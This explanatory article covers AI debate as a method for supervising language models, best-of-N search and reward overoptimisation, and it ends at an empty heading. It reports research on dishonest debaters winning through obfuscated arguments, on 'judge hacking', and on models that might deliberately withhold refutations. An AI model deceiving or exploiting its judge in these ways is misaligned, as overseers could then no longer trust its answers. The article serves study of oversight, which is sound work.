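# Best-of-N Sampling and Inference-Time Search in Language-Model Debates

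## Debate, refutation and the use of search in place of training

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two debaters, both language models, argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The winner of each debate earns a reward, so over many debates the models should learn to argue well and, if the design is sound, honestly.

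Training is expensive, and many experiments with language models have left the debaters untrained. They have instead used inference-time search, which spends extra computation on a finished model without changing its weights. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes many versions of a speech and a second model picks the one it rates most convincing. Other methods have the model rewrite a draft after criticism or explore a tree of possible moves for both sides. What these experiments show about debate depends a good deal on whether the extra speeches contain refutations, meaning statements that identify a real and checkable defect in an opponent's answer or argument.

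### The game and its honesty argument

Irving and colleagues proposed debate to address a limit of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks and recognise success at others they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, the systems keep responding to each other until they reach something the judge can check.

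In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from letting an opponent's error pass. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

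The paper gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each reply reverses which destination looks better. The judge hears a single line of argument, with nothing about beaches or the weather in February, because strong opponents go straight to the deciding point. That line stands in for the whole tree of arguments they could have made.

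Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The formal version replaces the judge with a fast program H that outputs 1 if Alice has made her case and 0 if she has not. In a debate of two moves about a question q, Alice wins if

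∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some statement x survives every possible reply y. Adding rounds adds alternating quantifiers. With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge of the same power with no debaters to help can settle only the much smaller class P.

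The incentive for honesty depends on Alice's statements having to survive every possible reply. A real Bob tries only some replies, so Alice can win with a false statement if he misses the only refutation. In another example from the 2018 paper, Alice gives a false count of the primes below 2ⁿ. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, so she is lying about at least one half, and Bob says which. They keep halving until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This check is easy, but Bob needs the true counts to identify the false half each time, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for computing them takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2). If he guesses, he has an even chance at each halving and reaches the lie with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

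*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an *obfuscated argument* as one containing a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. Under the classic debate rules, an honest debater who cannot identify the flaw loses, so a dishonest debater can win by deliberately using such arguments.

More recent theoretical work studies which arguments have flaws that an opponent can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, and Bob has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a lie by checking one random paper from her list. If she instead says that 50 papers out of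 99 support the claim, a single false entry may be enough to make it false, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this fragile. If every step gives him at least a 1/ρ chance, he reaches the flaw in an argument d levels deep with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, so even in this favourable case he finds it by trying many times. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least about ρᵈ queries.

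The finding matters more in reinforcement learning, where the judge scores a debater's speeches and an update makes the rewarded ones more likely. A refutation that the debater never writes can't earn a reward, however decisive it would have been. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues make their safety argument conditional on "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models are not leaving highly rewarded strategies untried, and they say that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. They worry mainly about a model that deliberately withholds a good counterargument, but a model that never finds it would do the same damage to the reward signal. Irving and colleagues had already described a related cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose for a while to the first one that goes back to lying.

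### One debate and what to measure in it

Suppose two debaters have read a short story about a lighthouse, and the judge has not. They debate why the keeper put out the lamp. One argues correctly that she did it to stop a smugglers' boat from finding the harbour, and the other argues falsely that she ran out of oil. The first quotes a line in which she watches a boat with no lights. The second quotes a line in which the last of the oil hisses in the burner. The quote is genuine but describes a different night. Two pages later, the keeper counts four full cans of oil under the stairs, which neither debater mentions.

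This is the *hidden-text setting*, in which the debaters can read a source text but the judge sees only the parts they quote. Software usually checks the quotations word for word. It would confirm that the line about the hissing oil is in the story but would not detect that the line is about the wrong night.

Suppose the judge picks the smugglers because a boat without lights sounds like part of a plot. The verdict is right, but nobody has refuted the other side. If the debate is rerun with a more polished speech for the oil, one that begins by granting that smugglers look plausible at first, the judge may well switch. A speech for the wrong answer would then have won using only genuine quotations. Only a speech that brought up the four cans would have been a refutation. Judges sometimes skip the checking that would distinguish these cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*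 (Elasky et al., 2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge on code and logic problems. In two of them, the judge's verification rate fell by tens of percentage points when a critic's speech was added to the transcript, and debate brought no benefit.

*Persuasiveness* is how often a judge picks the answer a debater defends, whether or not it is correct. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure it as a win rate, with each debater arguing both sides so that neither gains from being assigned the easier one. They convert win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂−E₁)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. *Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer, and Khan and colleagues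 measure it in debates between two copies of the same model. In the lighthouse example, the polished speech raises the persuasiveness of the debater for the oil and lowers judge accuracy. *Judge exploitation* is a rise in judge approval that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call it judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

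Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, a baseline that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) established. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers assign the model the false answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Most debate experiments also assign the answers, whereas in the 2018 game neither debater has to defend a false one. Experiments with assigned answers therefore test whether the honest side wins, but not whether a model would choose the honest side if it were free to.

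*Proposer accuracy* applies to games in which a model, the proposer, writes its own solution. It measures how often the selected solution is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict on it. It can be higher or lower than judge accuracy. If a judge gives a correct program a 40% chance of being right and a wrong one 30%, it rejects both and so misjudges the correct one, but selecting the higher-rated program still picks the correct one. If a judge rejects ten programs that are all wrong, judge accuracy is perfect and proposer accuracy is zero. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) treats proposer accuracy as the measure that matters for training, because training only needs a judge whose scores are informative on average.

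### Why researchers search first

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that the guarantees in debate theory apply to debaters that have converged in training. They tested untrained debaters as a proxy, and thought it sensible to check how debate behaves at inference before training with it. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) have since trained debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training them with a weaker model as judge.

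Search is easier to run than training because it needs only samples from a model, so it works on commercial systems whose weights outsiders cannot change. The experimenter also controls the amount of optimisation directly by choosing N, the number of candidate speeches. A debater gives the first speech it writes when N = 1, while at N = 16, written Bo16, a model called the *scorer* rates sixteen candidates and picks one. Khan and colleagues combined best-of-N with revision after criticism to make twenty debaters of different strengths from four language models. Arcadia Alignment set the optimisation pressure on each player separately, without the noise that the many settings of a reinforcement-learning run introduce.

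Replacing training with search may not save money. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, put the cost of a 100-step training run on a mid-sized open model at about $250, and a sweep of four configurations with three repeats at about $3,000. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to a stronger commercial model and cost about $500 for a single question. Searching for one good speech is cheap, but the cost multiplies with each additional turn searched.

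Researchers also disagree about what a failed search would mean. Arcadia Alignment holds that success under search is necessary but not sufficient for training with a given protocol to work. Wells and colleagues argue that best-of-N only finds behaviour the original model already produces with non-trivial probability, while reinforcement learning can move step by step towards behaviour the model almost never showed. If they are right, training could succeed where a modest search had found nothing, so success under search would not be necessary.

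### Two early trials

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues included a debate experiment that used search instead of training the debaters. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, each claimed a different digit, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel to the judge. The judge was a neural network trained to classify digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge to score the outcomes. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when it did not. These results are good, but the debaters could only reveal nonzero pixels from a small image, and they could not misreport a pixel. Debaters who make speeches have far more possible moves and can make false statements.

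In autumn 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic posted a progress update describing language-model debates that used best-of-N sampling. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were reduced to two choices each, with 1,586 questions for training and 500 held out. The judge could not see the passage. Each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one speech without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan wanted to see success with inference-time methods before using reinforcement learning. The search generated N speeches and kept the one that made the judge most confident in the assigned answer, with a one-line placeholder replacing the opponent's speech. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with both N and reinforcement learning, and the two gains were additive. However, the same judge picked the speeches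 and decided the debates, and Radhakrishnan agreed with a commenter that the rise with N was basically a sanity check.

The accuracy figures provide little evidence about search. Judge accuracy, averaged over all the debaters, rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps of training and 77.7% after 50, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed near 67%. But the judge was also learning from the correct answers during those steps, and its accuracy showed no strong trend against the debaters' Elo. In earlier runs with a fixed judge, the debaters had learned a stock opening for false answers, in which they conceded that the correct choice might look right at first glance and then claimed that a closer look favoured the other.

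The design also left little room for refutation, since a debater that has not seen the opposing speech can only guess at its errors. One published transcript, from the most heavily trained debater using best-of-16 sampling, concerns where a character called Dan took his companion. The correct answer is a prison. The speech for the false answer, a time-machine factory, relies on three quotations that the software verified. The speech for the prison includes the decisive line, about a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified.

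## What best-of-N selection can and cannot find

A best-of-N search can miss a refutation because none of the debater's N speeches contains one, or because the scorer rates another speech higher than the refutation. Drawing more samples helps with the first problem if refutations are rare but possible. It can make the second worse, because it also produces more bad speeches that the scorer might overrate.

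Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the same division for maths and programming problems. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, separately from how well a correct answer could be picked out. On the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had coverage of 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, picking an answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) raised the share of problems solved from 40.50% to 41.41% at best, so almost all of the newly found correct answers went unpicked. When a proof checker or a set of unit tests made the choice, the gains in coverage led directly to more solved problems, but debate is meant for questions that have no such checker.

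### Whether a refutation is among the samples

Suppose that a debater, given a particular question and transcript, writes a refutation with probability p each time it produces a speech. All N independent samples miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample independently has a probability p = 0.001 of containing a refutation, the chance that at least one of N samples contains it is about 1.6% at N = 16, 4.9% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples. A better scorer can't raise these figures, since even a perfect one can only select a refutation that the debater has written.

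If someone reads all N speeches and finds no refutation, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a single speech contains one, is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This is 17% for N = 16 and 5.8% for N = 50. Sixteen failures are therefore compatible with a debater that refutes its opponent one time in six, and also with one that never does. A study that keeps only the winning speech can't use this bound, because the scorer may have discarded a refutation.

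It also applies to one question at a time. A debater with p = 0.2 on one question in 200 and p = 0 on all the others has an average p of 0.001, but a thousand samples per question would give it coverage of only 0.5%, rather than the 63% it would have if p were 0.001 on every question. Brown and colleagues' results show a similar unevenness. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86%. Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of these problems with 10,000 samples per problem, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to the small amount of code in the models' training data.

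Arcadia Alignment describes a debate with this kind of failure. A proposer had written an incorrect program, and even the best-of-10 critic could not compute an input that made the program fail. The critic singled out one function as suspect and worked through two inputs by hand. The function gave the right answer on both, so the critic could only assert that some other input would break it.

The value of p depends on the set-up as well as the model. Arcadia Alignment ran their debaters without private reasoning to save money. Their critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment note that the judge was by then likely to distrust the whole critique. A batch can therefore contain a refutation that earns a low score.

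### Whether the scorer ranks it first

In the lighthouse story, suppose the debater for the smugglers mentions the four full cans of oil in 2% of its speeches. In another 5%, it makes a false claim that the scorer rates even higher, such as that the keeper only dreamed of the hissing burner. The scorer rates the remaining 93% below both. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Write p for the rate of refutations and q for the rate of convincing false speeches. The scorer selects a refutation only if the batch contains at least one refutation and no convincing false speech. The probability of having no convincing false speech is (1 − q)^N, and this includes batches that have no refutation either, which occur with probability (1 − p − q)^N. Subtracting these leaves

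(1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N.

| Samples (N) | Refutation in the batch | Refutation selected | Convincing false speech selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 12.7% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 2.8% | 96.2% |

Increasing N helps until N = 16 and then hurts. One more speech helps if the batch so far has neither a refutation nor a convincing false speech and the new one is a refutation, which happens with probability p(1 − p − q)^N. It hurts if the speech selected so far is a refutation and the new one is a convincing false speech. In small batches, the helpful case is far more common. As N grows, batches with neither kind of speech become rare, and by N = 16 the two cases are equally likely. At N = 64, the debater has usually written a refutation, but someone who read only the selected speeches would think it almost never does.

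The scorer in this example has an AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, of about 0.95. This means that when a refutation is compared with a randomly chosen speech of any other kind, the scorer gives the refutation a higher score 93 times out of 98. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows why a high AUROC can mislead. The paper derives the exact accuracy of best-of-N from the share of correct outputs at each score level, and when N is very large, only the share at the highest level determines accuracy. In the lighthouse example, every speech at that level is false. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise traces the shortfall of a sampling method to the combination of the generator's coverage and the verifier's pattern of errors.

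A scorer can also fail by giving all the candidates the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four the top mark, the choice between them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The judge's scores may still agree well with true quality over a whole dataset, because they are higher on questions that usually get good answers. But best-of-N depends on ranking several answers to the same question. Arcadia Alignment reduced ties by scoring each debate with the probability their judge gave to the word "yes". Asking the judge for five separate verdicts could have left many solutions tied at five out of five.

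### How far selection moves a model from its base

The subtraction in the lighthouse example is one case of a general rule. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns a given output with probability F^N − G^N. Here F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than this output, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Selection can therefore make an output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a debater writes a speech once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 1.6% of the time, however high it scores.

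Researchers usually describe the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best-of-N policy from its base model. For each selected output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under best-of-N and its probability under the base model, then average over the selected outputs. The standard formula for the result is

log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. To derive it, give each output a position u between 0 and 1 according to its rank in the scorer's ordering. Single samples from the base model are spread evenly over this range, and the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so the average log density is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is zero at N = 1, about 1.8 at N = 16, 2.9 at N = 50 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

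The divergence measures how unusual the selected outputs are for the base model, not how good they are. The formula doesn't include the scorer's accuracy, so a scorer that ranked speeches by an arbitrary serial number would produce the same divergence. Because the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, each further increase takes more samples. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as many samples and adds about 4 to the divergence.

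Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same thing twice, as with paragraphs of argument. They also show that, by the scorer's own ratings, a best-of-N output beats a single sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16, and that the rate is close to this limit when repeats are unlikely. So if one model both selects the speeches and decides the debates, as in Radhakrishnan's experiment, the win rate is nearly guaranteed to rise with N.

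### When more selection makes the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens to true quality as selection against an imperfect scorer increases. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used these labels to train smaller scorers of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with the small scorers and checked the winners with the large one. The true score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, it followed

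R = d(α − βd),

where α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data both improved the true score, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

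Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to selection pushing outputs beyond anything in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the scorer doesn't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, only by less than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues did not study models that actively manipulate their scorer, because they thought their models were too weak to do so. They warn that their curves might not hold in that case, which may be the closest to debate because debaters are instructed to win over a judge.

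Recent theory traces the cause to the extreme upper tail of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the value of best-of-N as an average of true quality over the scorer's ranking, weighted by N·u^(N−1), where u is an output's quantile in that ranking. With N = 16, half of this weight falls on the top 4.2% of outputs, and with N = 64, on the top 1.1%. The scorer's performance on typical speeches therefore has little effect on the outcome of a large search.

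*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct outputs and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed, incorrect outputs can come out on top despite a lower average, provided their scores vary enough. Suppose refutations have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while false speeches have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the debater writes both equally often, false speeches outnumber refutations by about 17 to 1 among those scoring above 4. Bluffs in a debate could well follow this pattern, with most scoring poorly and a few scoring very high.

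Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put limits on the damage. Applied to refutations, one of their theorems says that best-of-N falls short of always producing a refutation by at most about

e^(−Np) + √(N·ε²),

up to constant factors. The term e^(−Np) is roughly the chance that the batch contains no refutation, and it shrinks as N grows. In the other term, ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary outputs. That error can be small on average because bad mistakes are rare, but a large batch will probably include some of them. In the lighthouse example, ε² is about 0.05 if the false speeches get full marks, so the second term reaches 1 at N = 20 and the theorem guarantees nothing after that. Upper bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow at about this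 rate.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. As stated, the theorem is too broad. If 90% of speeches are ordinary, 9% are refutations that score higher, 0.99% are false speeches that score higher still, and 0.01% are refutations so clear that they score highest of all, the chance of selecting a refutation rises from 9% at N = 1 to 56% at N = 10, falls to 15% at N = 200, and rises again to 99% at N = 50,000. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Otherwise, a search that gets worse between 16 and 200 samples might recover with far more, although few researchers would pay for 50,000 versions of a speech.

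The amount of data used to train the scorer also limits how much search is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them with N up to 8,192. The best true score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that range. In their theoretical model, N shouldn't go much beyond the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, because further selection gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. This limit is hard to apply to debates, where the scorer is often a prompted general-purpose language model rather than one trained on comparisons for the task.

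Some selection methods soften the decline. Khalaf and colleagues made a scorer wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50, choosing at random with a preference for higher scores gave true scores about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N. Setting the strength of that preference required a sample of responses with known true quality, which people using debate on hard questions would lack. Huang and colleagues instead limit how strongly a high score can favour rare outputs, so that their guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises that method as too conservative and subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, kept improving with N, while that of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

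Both methods penalize unusual outputs that score well. That makes sense when most of those high scores are mistakes by the scorer. But a penalty strong enough to remove the bluffs could also remove a refutation that a debater writes only once in a thousand speeches.

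## Selecting persuasive speeches when the judge cannot see the text

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that in debates about short stories the judge could not read, the debaters that won most often also tended to leave the judge with the right answer. If the judge had behaved like the imperfect scorers that Gao and colleagues studied, searching harder for persuasive speeches would eventually have made its verdicts worse. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make debaters more persuasive, but they also varied the underlying model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from search.

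### Stories, quotations and word limits

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Radhakrishnan had also used. They kept only questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges would know them. A question qualified only if every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had answered it correctly. From the four possible answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators considered most plausible. The honest debater therefore usually had something in the story to quote, and the dishonest one had an answer that was not absurd.

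A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, the two debaters write at the same time and see only the speeches from earlier rounds. They are told to present their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and reply to the opponent's criticism in the third. They can reason privately before each speech.

Some of the rules compensate for weaknesses in the main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which was then OpenAI's leading model. It preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues limited speeches to 150 words. It also tended to favour an answer because of its position in the list, so they had it judge every transcript twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. The software that checked quotations ignored punctuation and capital letters. Under the first version of its instructions, GPT-4-Turbo gave unverified quotations as much weight as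 verified ones. It discounted them only after Khan and colleagues made the instructions more explicit.

One published debate is about a hike that a boy called Eddie takes with his neighbour Teena. The correct answer is that they look for uranium, find none and have lunch. The wrong answer is that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way. The debater for the wrong answer quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make isotopes. In the second round, the other debater objects that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The lighthouse debate had no refutation of this kind. Khan and colleagues chose the hike debate to illustrate a successful debate, so it may not be typical.

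### How best-of-N picked each speech

The debater model writes N speeches for each turn. For N between 2 and 16, Khan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, to 0.8. To get enough speeches of the right length, they drew three samples for every speech they needed, so one turn at N = 16 took 48 samples.

The software removes the private reasoning from each candidate and checks its quotations. It then adds the candidate to the transcript of the earlier rounds. The opponent's speech for the current round does not exist yet, because both sides write at once, so a fixed line takes its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scorer, also GPT-4-Turbo, reads this transcript without seeing the story. Its instructions are much like the judge's, but it must reply with a single letter, A or B. The candidate's score is the logarithm of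 the probability that the scorer gives to the debater's own letter:

score(x) = log P(own answer | T, x, d),

where T is the transcript so far, x is the candidate speech and d is the dummy line. If the letter is not among the scorer's five most likely replies, the candidate gets a score of −100, which in practice rules it out. The candidate with the highest score goes into the debate.

In an example from the paper, the search compares two candidate speeches for the claim that a story's narrator does not regard a character called Gorb as a hero. Their scores are −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.3%. Both would easily beat an opponent who offered no argument, and the search picks the first.

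No candidate is scored against the speech that the opponent gives in that round. A candidate has to beat only the dummy line, whereas Alice's statement in the formula from the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues has to survive every possible reply y. In the first round, a genuine quotation from the wrong scene can therefore score as well as one from the right scene, because nothing in the transcript shows that the scene is wrong. Third-round speeches receive no reply, so the opponent cannot challenge a misleading quotation that first appears there during the debate.

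From the second round on, the scorer does see the opponent's earlier speeches, so it can reward speeches that refute them. In the debate about the hike, it could have compared the claim about dinner with the isotope speech from the first round. There is some evidence that the earlier speeches affected its scores, because as the rounds went on, GPT-4-Turbo gave lower probabilities to candidate speeches for the wrong answer and higher ones to those for the correct answer.

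### Rating twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues set the zero of their Elo scale at Claude 2.1, a model from Anthropic, using its first speech without any search. Across their three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79. The gap is 62 points, so the Elo formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo wins

1/(1 + 10^(−62/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.70) ≈ 59%

of the debates between them, averaged over both assignments of the answers.

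The tournament had seven debaters based on GPT-4-Turbo, seven on Claude 2.1, five on the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo and one on Claude 1.3. Most used best-of-N with N up to 32, and some revised their speeches after criticism, a method that produced less persuasive debaters than best-of-N. Khan and colleagues held four Swiss-style rounds, which pair debaters with similar records, so they needed 40 matches instead of the 190 required to play every pair. In each match, the debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

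They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers, written Eᶜ and Eᴵ. The first debater, when it has the correct answer, should beat the second with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judge accuracy was higher when the debater was highly rated.

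When a debater meets its own copy, both sides have the same pair of ratings, so the predicted judge accuracy depends only on Eᶜ − Eᴵ. It is 76% when the difference is 200 points and 50% when the difference is zero. The self-play debates therefore repeat the tournament's finding on new questions but don't add a different kind of evidence for it.

To show how much search added, the table gives the percentage of debates that the first debater won according to each of three judges. Of the three, only GPT-4-Turbo also scored the speeches during selection.

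| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: Bo16 against Bo1 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 64.3 |
| Claude 2.1: Bo4 against Bo1 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude 2.1: Bo16 against Bo4 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: Bo16 against Bo4 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: Bo16 against Bo8 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo Bo32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo Bo8 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 69.6 |

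Search helped GPT-3.5-Turbo a lot. For GPT-4-Turbo, doubling N from 8 to 16 made almost no difference, and best-of-16 and best-of-32 were also about equal. Khan and colleagues suggest that best-of-32 may have suffered from its higher temperature of 1.0, which could have made the speeches too varied. That can't explain why best-of-8 and best-of-16 were so close, because they used the same temperature. The scores in the Gorb example suggest another reason. If a strong model's better candidates all score close to 100% against the dummy line, the scores give little information about which speech would do best against a real opponent.

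The design also pulls win rates towards 50%. If the correct answer always won, every debater would win exactly half its debates after swapping sides. A result near 50% can therefore mean that two debaters are equally good or that the answer they defended mattered more than their skill. The tournament also never paired GPT-4-Turbo without search against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N alone, so the effect of search on the strongest model has to be estimated from the fitted ratings.

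### Accuracy with sixteen samples

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling for their main comparison of debate and consultancy. Consultants could write up to 300 words per speech so that debate and consultancy transcripts had the same total length. Both GPT-4-Turbo and people served as judges, without access to the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
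| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 92.5% when it could read the story. The model figures in the table come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400. On that set, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one who could read the story.

For the human study, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. In the final test, they gave 953 verdicts on the 47 questions, assigning each answer a confidence between 5% and 95%. The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript and when they could ask questions between rounds, although asking questions did not improve their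 accuracy in debates. Excluding debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The 60% figure for people with no help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice.

Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters behind the 76% and 54% figures, though Quanta Magazine later reported that the models "had been trained specifically to be persuasive".

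Debate also seems to have helped without best-of-N. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran Khan and colleagues' code on 40 questions with N = 1 and GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge got 33 questions right (82.5%) after a debate and 16 (40%) with no help. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the difference between Fleming's 82.5% and the original 76%, but the gain over no help is much too large to be chance. Khan and colleagues also ran seven smaller experiments with human judges before their final test, using different GPT-4 debaters, and the first used no search. Across these and the final test, people judged between 86% and 92% of the non-interactive debates correctly. The questions, instructions and word limits changed between experiments, so the results cannot isolate the effect of N, but they don't suggest that people needed best-of-16 to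 reach this accuracy.

### Other judges and another scorer

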